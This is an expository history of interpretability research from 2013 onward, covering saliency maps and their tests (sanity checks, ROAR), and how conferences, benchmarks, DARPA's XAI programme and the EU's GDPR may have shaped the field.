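# How venues, benchmarks and funding have shaped interpretability research

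## What interpretability researchers do, and how institutions can influence them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains the behaviour or inner workings of trained models. Most of those models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure sets them from examples. Developers design the procedure, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting computation.

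Interpretability researchers have changed their preferred methods several times since 2013, partly because of new models and technical results. The conferences that published the work, the benchmarks used to score it and the organisations that funded it may also have contributed, though how much is disputed.

### Networks, features and explanations

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each of its units, or neurons, multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A neuron with weights *w* and offset *b* therefore turns an input *x* into *a* = *f*(*w*·*x* + *b*). The result *a* is the neuron's activation, and a layer's activations are the list of numbers it passes on. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds a score for each label,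 such as "dog" or "fire engine", but the numbers in the lists between them are unlabeled.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those lists, such as a curved edge or a sentence being in French. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per feature, but they found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore treat a feature as a direction in the activations. They look for a list of numbers *d*, the same length as the layer's list of activations *h*, such that the dot product *d*·*h* is large when the property is present.

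Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for explaining such a system. Knowledge of the network's mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. They mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model can score well on holiday photographs, but an explanation that pointed to the fins would sound sensible and be wrong. It would lack what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

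Some researchers study why a model gave a particular output, while others study how it solves a whole class of problems. The second group uses two approaches. In reverse engineering, they split the network into parts, propose a role for each part and then test the proposal. In the other approach, they start from a concept and search for it in the network, often with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

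From about 2013, researchers explained image classifiers mainly with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. From about 2017, a smaller group looked for circuits, small sets of connected network parts that carry out one identifiable computation. In 2023 and 2024, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Since 2025, more researchers have started from a practical task on current models and asked whether any interpretability method beats simple alternatives.

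These are changes of emphasis, and the old methods did not disappear. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out that saliency maps and studies of individual neurons emerged at about the same time. Who invented each therefore needs less explanation than why one attracted many researchers earlier than the other.

### Venues, benchmarks and money

A venue is a place where researchers present or publish work. In machine learning the most prestigious venues are conferences with full peer review, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference. Its review is usually lighter, and researchers who present a paper at a non-archival workshop may still publish it elsewhere. Journals accept longer papers and take longer to review them. Companies decide what appears on their own blogs, while readers judge posts on public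 forums after they are published.

A benchmark combines a task, a dataset and a metric so that researchers can rank methods by score. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking in machine learning to government funders who wanted to know what their grants had achieved. Companies now choose many of the benchmarks themselves. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks that eleven AI developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. For 63.2 per cent of these benchmarks, only one developer reported a result.

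Funding comes from state agencies, philanthropic foundations, companies that employ their own researchers, and venture investors. Each funder can ask for something different. For example, a foundation may want to reduce risk from AI, while an investor may want a product.

### Four routes of influence

Reviewers and editors select what gets published, but this steers a field only if their choices lean in some direction. The best experiments on machine-learning review measured how noisy the choices are, not which way they lean. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which a random tenth of submissions went to two independent committees. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reports came out, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0 per cent. Random decisions at the same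 acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1 per cent. One committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. For talks and "spotlights", the most prominent slots, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers between 2017 and 2025, and finds no robust trend.

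Noise of this size is hard on authors, but it does not push a field towards any topic, because it affects saliency papers and circuits papers alike. A preference shared by most reviewers would push the field, but the NeurIPS experiment was poorly suited to detecting one, because both committees came from the same community and would have shared it.

Institutions also reward some results over others, and researchers who expect the reward adjust their work before any reviewer sees it. Koch and colleagues measured how much machine-learning researchers concentrate on the same datasets. They computed a Gini coefficient for each of 133 research tasks from Papers With Code, a community catalogue of papers and datasets. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use a single one. Controlling for task size and age, it rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, and the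 median task had a coefficient of 0.60 by 2020. In a related sample of 43,140 dataset uses, more than half involved datasets from twelve institutions.

The pattern was weaker in language research, where communities also relied more on their own data. In the median language community, 27.4 per cent of papers used datasets made for some other task, against 71.9 per cent in the median computer-vision community. Koch and colleagues raise the possibility that the twelve institutions set everybody's agenda, but say that evidence for it is beyond the scope of their study.

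In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied what successful papers present as good. They annotated by hand more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Performance appeared as a value in 96 per cent of the papers, generalization in 89 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Only 15 per cent gave any justification for a link to a societal need. An interpretability paper that explains an existing model without improving its accuracy can claim novelty, but not the performance that almost all of these papers claimed.

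Birhane and colleagues deliberately sought papers that both reflect and shape the field's values, and they warn against generalising mechanically from their sample. The sample also includes only successful papers, so it cannot show what reviewers rejected or what nobody wrote.

Researchers disagree about whether this reward system has done harm. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, a *Position* (2026) paper, criticises the field for judging work by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealised settings. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is more favourable, concluding that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

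A third way institutions influence research is by paying for tools and computing. Companies have a growing share in the most visible work. Birhane and colleagues found corporate funding or authors behind 45 per cent of the papers they studied from 2008–09 and 79 per cent of those from 2018–19. Counting authors alone, the later figure was 55 per cent. An automated count that they cite put the corporate share of all papers in 2019 at 30 per cent for ICML and 35 per cent for NeurIPS. Reviewers had already accepted all of these papers, so their selection can't fully explain why the corporate share is higher among the most visible ones. Computing power is one plausible reason, though company researchers may also be better known. In interpretability, access to models matters as much as computing. Researchers can't study a model's activations without access to its internals, so a company that keeps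 its weights private also decides who can examine the model.

Finally, institutions decide who enters the field, through doctoral places, fellowships, training courses and jobs. The effect is slow and can outlast the funding, because people tend to keep using the methods they learned first. In an early example, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave large annual grants from the 1960s to AI groups at a few elite universities. Edward Feigenbaum, who benefited from the grants, later recalled that being a student of the right founder made someone an insider.

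### Telling influence from coincidence

An institution has steered research if researchers would have studied different things had it chosen differently. A foundation that funds work its grantees would have done anyway has supported that work without steering it. This test is strict, and usually nobody can apply it directly.

The best case from AI as a whole also concerns DARPA. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) reconstructs it from archives and 45 interviews, and also analyses 90,000 papers from 14 venues. Until the mid-1980s DARPA gave AI researchers large grants with few conditions. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest instead. Teams would run speech-recognition programs on unseen recordings, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. The first round, in 1987,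 matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the firm BBN. The statistical model won narrowly, and the next year, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

The statistical technique dated from the 1960s, and theory-minded linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". DARPA changed how progress was measured, which seems to have steered researchers toward it. But Koch and Peterson also report that earlier computers had been too weak, and digital data too scarce, to train such models properly. If DARPA had kept awarding grants as before, the statistical turn might have come some years later, but it probably would still have happened.

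The same test gives a weaker result for 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but researchers could now train a far larger version on graphics processors with a very large dataset. Neural networks were making similar gains on other problems. The contest made the result hard to ignore, but researchers would probably have turned to deep learning without it.

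Changes in interpretability research may also have causes other than institutions, such as new types of model. Davies and Khakzar say the field moved from saliency maps to mechanistic work because foundation models, large general-purpose networks such as those behind chatbots, replaced classifiers. People naturally ask which pixels mattered when a model labels a photograph, but when a model writes an essay, they want to know what it has learned. Researchers may also drop a method because it fails a test, and some changes may be due to individual leaders whose taste and energy attract others.

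These explanations lead to different predictions. If new models caused a change, it should show up in every community that worked on those models, whoever paid for the work. If a method's failure caused it, researchers should abandon the method after the bad result, even where their funding and venues stayed the same. If a leader caused it, the method should follow that person from one employer to the next. Institutions look more important where two communities had similar models and the same published results but studied different things. In practice the causes mix, since a leader with a grant can hire, and a failed test matters more if a prominent venue publishes it.

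### What the usual evidence can show

Citation counts show which papers drew attention, and researchers have used them to trace how far interpretability work on language models has spread into the wider field. The counts do not distinguish citations that build on a method from those that criticize it, and they leave out projects that nobody started.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022 and also asked them to guess each other's answers. Respondents greatly overestimated how much their community believed in the usefulness of benchmarks. This suggests that authors may pursue higher benchmark scores to satisfy reviewers who care about scores less than the authors suppose, though a survey cannot show how often that happens.

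A call for papers is good evidence of what a venue's organisers wanted. To show that the call influenced research, one would need to compare researchers' work before and after it, and ideally also compare that work with work at a similar venue that made no such call.

Researchers' own statements are the most direct evidence of what they would have done without the grant or the deadline. But researchers have a stake in the answer, remember imperfectly, and misjudge the institutions around them. At NeurIPS 2021, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the median author gave a submission about a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, when roughly a quarter were accepted.

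Official documents can be even more misleading. Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA staff found the researchers' military justifications so poor that they wrote their own and attached them to the proposals without the researchers ever seeing them. A historian with only those files would conclude that military needs had directed the work. Surveys of interpretability by its own researchers should be read with some of the same caution. Sharkey and colleagues offer one of the fullest accounts of what interpretability researchers should do next, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled on behalf of a funder, Schmidt Sciences.

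## 2013–2018: Saliency maps, image classification and the first government programme

Two papers from the last weeks of 2013 set the pattern for the next five years of interpretability research. Both came from computer-vision groups and were about convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. These networks worked remarkably well, but nobody could explain in much detail why.

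### How to compute a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, asked which pixels of a photograph most influence the score for a given class. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would answer the question. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum over all possible pictures, but for small changes to one picture *I*₀ it behaves roughly like one:

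*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

Each number in *w* is the derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel, meaning the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each derivative. For a colour picture, it shows the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels. One pass of backpropagation, which is also used to adjust a network's weights in training, computes all the derivatives, so the maps are very quick to make.

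If a picture has three pixels and its score for "dog" is *S* = 4*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃², then pixel values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.49. The derivatives are 4*x*₂ = 0.8, 4*x*₁ = 2.0 and 2*x*₃ = 0.6, so the saliency map marks the second pixel as the most important. Brightening that pixel from 0.20 to 0.21 raises the score by 0.02, as the derivative predicts. In another picture, with values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the derivatives are 3.6, 0.4 and 0.6, so the map marks the first pixel as the most important. Each map therefore applies to one prediction about one picture. It shows only the effect of small changes, so it does not show how much each pixel contributed to the first picture's score of 0.49.

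Four later methods changed parts of this procedure. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages each filter's derivatives over the whole picture, weights the filter's response grid by that average, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive values. The result is a smooth patch of colour over one region, which is easier to read than scattered bright pixels.

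LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It hides random patches of the picture and records the network's score each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The same procedure works on text and tables, and on models that are not neural networks.

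*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addressed a flaw in the plain derivative. Once a network's score for its answer is near its maximum, brightening a pixel may not change the score, so the derivative can be close to zero even for the pixels that raised it. The paper's method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference picture, often a black one, and gradually changes it into the real picture. For each pixel, it averages the derivative along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change. The results for all the pixels add up to the difference between the network's scores for the two pictures.

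SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It gives each pixel its average effect when the pixels are switched on one at a time, across every possible order. In the three-pixel picture, the first pixel adds nothing if it comes on before the second and 0.4 if it comes on afterwards, so its share is 0.2. With many pixels there are far too many orders to try, so in practice SHAP approximates the average.

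| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Share of the score, from a black reference picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP give the same shares in this example, though in general they can differ. Both give the first two pixels equal shares, while the derivative puts the second far ahead. None of these results is wrong, because "Which pixels mattered?" has more than one meaning, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between the answers. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) names this as a major limitation of visualisation, since the inventors of a method typically judged its pictures themselves, by eye. From 2018 other researchers devised tests, which some popular maps failed.

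### Visualisation improves a classifier

The other 2013 paper, Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had a check that did not rely on visual judgement. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without understanding these networks, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. Their tool runs a trained network backwards. It keeps one activation in an inner layer, sets the others in that layer to zero, and passes the result back to the pixels through reversed versions of the network's operations. One of those operations, pooling, keeps only the strongest response in each small region, so it has no exact inverse. The tool approximates one by recording where each strongest response came from. Simonyan and colleagues soon showed that the procedure is nearly the same as taking a derivative.

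Zeiler and Fergus used the tool to look at the first two layers of AlexNet. The first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse detail but few for anything in between. The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely, because the first layer's filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. They shrank those filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step to two.

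On ImageNet, a network made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. On the validation pictures, the error of a single network fell from 18.1 per cent for a copy of AlexNet to 16.5 per cent for the modified version. Six networks combined, one of which also had wider middle layers, had an error of 14.8 per cent on the test set, the best published result at the time.

This is good evidence of a practical gain, because the score measured classification and did not depend on how convincing the visualisations looked. But it is a single case, and Zeiler and Fergus did not compare their diagnosis with a plain search over filter sizes and steps, which might have led to the same settings.

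The paper also contains a simpler experiment that resembles LIME. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and watched the output. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply, and if a ball was still in view the network predicted "tennis ball". Activity in the inner layer also fell when the square covered the part of the picture that the visualisation had picked out. They took this drop as confirmation that the visualisations were genuine.

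### Why images dominated

The basic idea was older than AlexNet. Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar technique to a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues, who had applied it to Bayesian classifiers. ImageNet gave the idea a much larger audience. Both groups of 2013 worked with its photographs and with networks close to AlexNet, so readers could compare their results. Photographs also need no specialist knowledge to interpret, since anyone can see whether the bright area lies on the dog.

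The contest also provided a way to score saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects and entered the 2013 localisation event. Their network, trained only on labels, not boxes, had an error of 46.4 per cent, compared with the winner's 29.9 per cent. That was still better than the 50.0 per cent error of their entry from the previous year, an older type of system trained with boxes.

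A localisation score is an awkward test of explanations, however, because a map scores well for marking the object whether or not the network used it. For the models that identified fish by the anglers' fingers, a misleading map that outlined the fish would score better than an accurate one that highlighted the fingers.

Machine-learning venues also focused more on images than on text. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that "machine learning" used to refer primarily to computer vision. They cite Saphra's count of ICML 2020 papers, in which over three times as many referenced CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, as referenced any computational-linguistics conference. The count covers machine learning in general, at one conference in one year slightly after this period, but it suggests that an author with a new explanation method would have needed to explain less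 at ICML if the examples were photographs.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language model researchers used saliency maps only occasionally and relied more on probes and other ways of examining a model's internals. In computer vision, saliency was so dominant that Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from it.

ImageNet combined images and classification, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Davies and Khakzar emphasise classification, but researchers also built text classifiers, and saliency was never as popular for those.

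### DARPA pays for explanations

DARPA, whose speech-recognition contest had pushed AI towards statistics in the 1980s, began to plan a programme on explanation in 2015. The agency spent a year surveying researchers before it settled on a structure, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and evaluator. DARPA published its call for proposals on 10 August 2016.

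DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, focused on the "end user", such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation or an operator deciding when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. Bidders could modify deep networks to learn more explainable features, build models with a more interpretable structure, or approximate an opaque model from the outside. The call cited Zeiler and Fergus as a small step in the first approach and LIME as an example of the third.

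The next day, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told prospective bidders to expect eight to twelve teams, each receiving $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven teams, plus a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation, and work started in May 2017. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, reported that one of the eleven, led by Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year, the top of Gunning's range.

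DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the whole programme in fiscal year 2017. DARPA (2019) listed $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and requested $26.1 million for 2020. The total is about $73 million if Congress granted the request in full, not counting 2021. The stated reason for the programme was that commanders and troops would not trust autonomous systems that could not explain themselves. This military purpose also affected the research, because bidders had to take their test problems from data analysis or autonomous systems, areas that DARPA had chosen to match military needs.

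The programme's most unusual requirement was evidence from users. Teams had to combine a model with an explanation interface, give both to people with a job to do, and measure the effect. DARPA's measures included satisfaction, task performance, whether users trusted the system when they should, and the user's "mental model", such as whether they could predict what the system would do next. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, set out four conditions for the first evaluations in late 2018. Some users would get no explanations, some an explanation for every decision, and some partial explanations, while a control group would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. DARPA ranked the explanation of individual decisions, which is what a saliency map offers, as the "most basic capability".

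The original plan, like the speech contest, had teams work on common problems. After 18 months on problems of their own choice, they were to spend 30 months on ones set by the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator. Gunning had also asked bidders to think of problems that could grow into an open international competition. The managers later dropped the common problems because they came to think they would learn more from a variety of approaches in many domains. The laboratory then scored how well each team had designed its user studies.

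That may have been good science, since an analyst and a drone operator need different explanations. It also meant the programme never ranked explanation methods against each other. In speech recognition, funders had used a single error rate to decide whom to fund, and researchers had followed that measure. The explanation programme was well funded but had no such measure, so it had less influence on which methods outside researchers chose.

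### What DARPA found

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, though researchers supervised only about 1,900 of them directly. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's last manager, listed the main findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. Sometimes the effort of interpreting an explanation made people perform worse. Users could evidently like explanations that did not help them, so a researcher who measured only satisfaction would have overrated many explanations.

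In one study, radiologists saw example scans chosen to convey how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's diagnosis more accurately than they could diagnose the condition themselves. The examples succeeded if the aim was to understand the algorithm, but the result does not show that patients would get better diagnoses.

Some of the funded work used explanations to improve the classifier itself, as Zeiler and Fergus had done. A Berkeley team's "guided zoom" compares the evidence behind a prediction with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the label if the two do not match. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. DARPA had initially assumed that more explainable models would be less accurate, but by the end of the programme Gunning and colleagues had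 seen evidence that explanation can sometimes improve accuracy.

Their retrospective also records failures. The psychology team failed to build the computer model of explanation that DARPA had ordered, although its descriptive models helped the other teams design their studies. No single solution worked for everyone, because different users needed different explanations. One participating team described its own experience in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*. It found that many agents trained by trial and error looked capable but were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation at all.

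### A disputed right and an undefined word

In April 2016, four months before DARPA's call, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of a decision about them.

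Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in their reply, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. On their reading, the binding articles require only general information about how a system works. A recital, part of the preamble, mentions explanations of specific decisions, but recitals have no binding force of their own. Other lawyers took Goodman and Flaxman's side. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025 that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Papers that cited a European right to explanation in 2017 therefore relied on a contested reading of a law that did not yet apply.

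Goodman and Flaxman presented their paper in June 2016 at ICML's first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, which ran again in 2017 and 2018. At the same 2016 workshop, Zachary Lipton presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which he complained that authors called their models interpretable as if everyone agreed what that meant, though they meant quite different things. Some wanted grounds for trust, others hints about cause and effect, and others fair decisions. They also differed on which properties made a model interpretable. A model might be transparent because a person could work through its whole calculation, or because each of its parts had an intuitive meaning. Or it might stay opaque and come with an explanation after the fact, such as a saliency map.

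Lipton warned that explanations of this last kind can be plausible but misleading, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. Lipton also argued that simple models are not always easier to interpret, since a linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network that works on raw ones.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, one of the workshop's organisers, turned the complaint into a proposal in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They distinguished three levels of evaluation:

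- **Application-grounded:** experts do their real job with the explanation, as when doctors make diagnoses.
- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, stands in for quality.

Both the cost and the strength of the evidence fall from the first level to the third. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the third level was suitable mainly for types of model that people had already tested, or for cases where experiments on people would be premature or unethical. DARPA was funding evaluation at the first two levels. Papers that only showed a few persuasive heat maps were not really doing evaluation at any of the three.

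A symposium on interpretable machine learning at NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) in December 2017 included a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it does. Caruana had a well-known example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. They had died less often in the training data because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger disagreed, and LeCun argued that thorough testing matters more than explanation. But the asthma rule would have scored well on test data from the same hospitals, because it was accurate there, so someone would have had to suspect the problem before they could catch it by testing.

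### Did money and rules create the demand?

The order of events makes it unlikely that DARPA or the European Union created the demand for explanations of single predictions. Simonyan and colleagues had a European Research Council grant named VisRec and a graphics processor donated by NVIDIA. Zeiler and Fergus thanked the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and the Sloan Foundation. LIME came out six months before DARPA's call, and its case for explanations rested on trust. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP were all public by the end of May 2017, the month DARPA's teams began work. The European law came before these three methods and may have had some influence on them, but researchers had been making saliency maps for more than two years before it.

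In 2013, the people who wanted explanations were mostly building classifiers and hoped to understand or improve them. DARPA later wanted explanations for people who use a system, and the European debate was about people affected by a system's decisions. An analyst who receives a recommendation and an applicant who is refused a loan both want a single decision explained, which saliency methods already offered to do. Funding and regulation therefore probably helped keep single predictions at the centre of the field, though the focus on them came earlier. This influence was limited. Researchers who studied language still used mostly other methods, even though neither the law nor DARPA's call was confined to images.

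DARPA's clearest effect was on evaluation. Few machine-learning groups would have recruited users on that scale for a conference paper, because reviewers might accept the paper without a user study. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues make the broader claim that the programme was a catalyst for research both inside and outside it. But they were judging their own work, and the field was growing anyway. They do not compare the eleven winning teams with those that bid and lost, which would be a fairer test.

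## 2018–2022: Tests that saliency maps failed

While DARPA's teams were recruiting thousands of users, researchers at Google Brain devised two tests of saliency maps that required no users. Anyone with a trained network could run the tests and report the results in a conference paper. Both tests became public in 2018, and several popular methods did badly on them.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map showing what a network has learned should, at a minimum, change when that learning is erased. They computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. They then randomised each lower layer in turn, until no learned weights remained, and after each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. For Inception v3,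 an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps.

In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. A method that gives much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one cannot be showing how pictures relate to labels.

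The plain derivative and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the derivative that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps are much crisper than the plain derivative's, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps together, failed too.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of its shares almost at once but changed their sizes much less, and a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph. One reason is that the method multiplies by each pixel's change from the reference picture. With a black reference, a bright object on a dark background shows up almost regardless of the derivative.

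Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, an image-processing routine that uses no trained network, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. Edges usually lie on the object, so the viewer sees an outlined bird and assumes the outline is why the network answered "bird".

### Deleting pixels and retraining

A saliency map that changes with the network can still mark the wrong pixels. One check is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls. But the damaged pictures look unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Deleting a random 90 per cent of the pixels cut an ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68 to about 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures with the same damage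 reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the pictures.

The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark ranks the pixels in every training and test picture by the importance a saliency map assigns them. It replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. A better ranking should cause a larger fall in accuracy. Random deletion and an edge detector serve as baselines.

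| How pixels were ranked | Accuracy with top 50% deleted | Accuracy with top 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Derivative | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 39.23 | 10.41 |

These are percentages on ImageNet, averaged over five networks. With 90 per cent of pixels deleted, the three standard methods also did worse than random on sets of bird and food photographs. The two methods that did well add random noise to a picture fifteen times and compute a derivative map each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the fifteen values for each pixel, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the values without squaring them, did no better than a single map. Been Kim, who co-invented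 SmoothGrad, also co-authored both tests.

Part of the bad result comes from how ROAR handled signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives ranked as least important. When they squared the values first, all three standard methods did slightly better than random. In the randomisation test, by contrast, integrated gradients looked worst when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs. This seemingly minor choice can therefore make the same method look better or worse.

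A second problem is harder to fix, because ROAR trains a new network, while the map explains the old one. For the fish classifier, an accurate map would mark the anglers' fingers. Once the fingers are removed from the images, a new network can learn to use the fins instead, so accuracy may barely fall, and the accurate map would then score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant information can hide the effect of deletion, which is partly why they tested several levels of deletion.

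ROAR also required a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets, including some for a companion test that kept the top pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to compare eight methods, but did so on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

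### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the randomisation result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it even if the method works. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

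Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they argue that the test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods once someone picks the task carefully. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes that one failure doesn't prove a method is insensitive to weights in general.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the measure of similarity. Researchers often compare maps with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which for two matching patches *A* and *B* includes the factor

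(2σ*ᴀʙ* + *C*) / (σ*ᴀ*² + σ*ʙ*² + *C*)

Here σ*ᴀʙ* is the covariance of the patches, or how far their values rise and fall together, σ*ᴀ*² and σ*ʙ*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance and the factor are both about zero. The test then counts the map as greatly changed, so it passes even though noise explains nothing. Derivatives of deep networks look rather like noise, which gives the plain derivative an unfair advantage.

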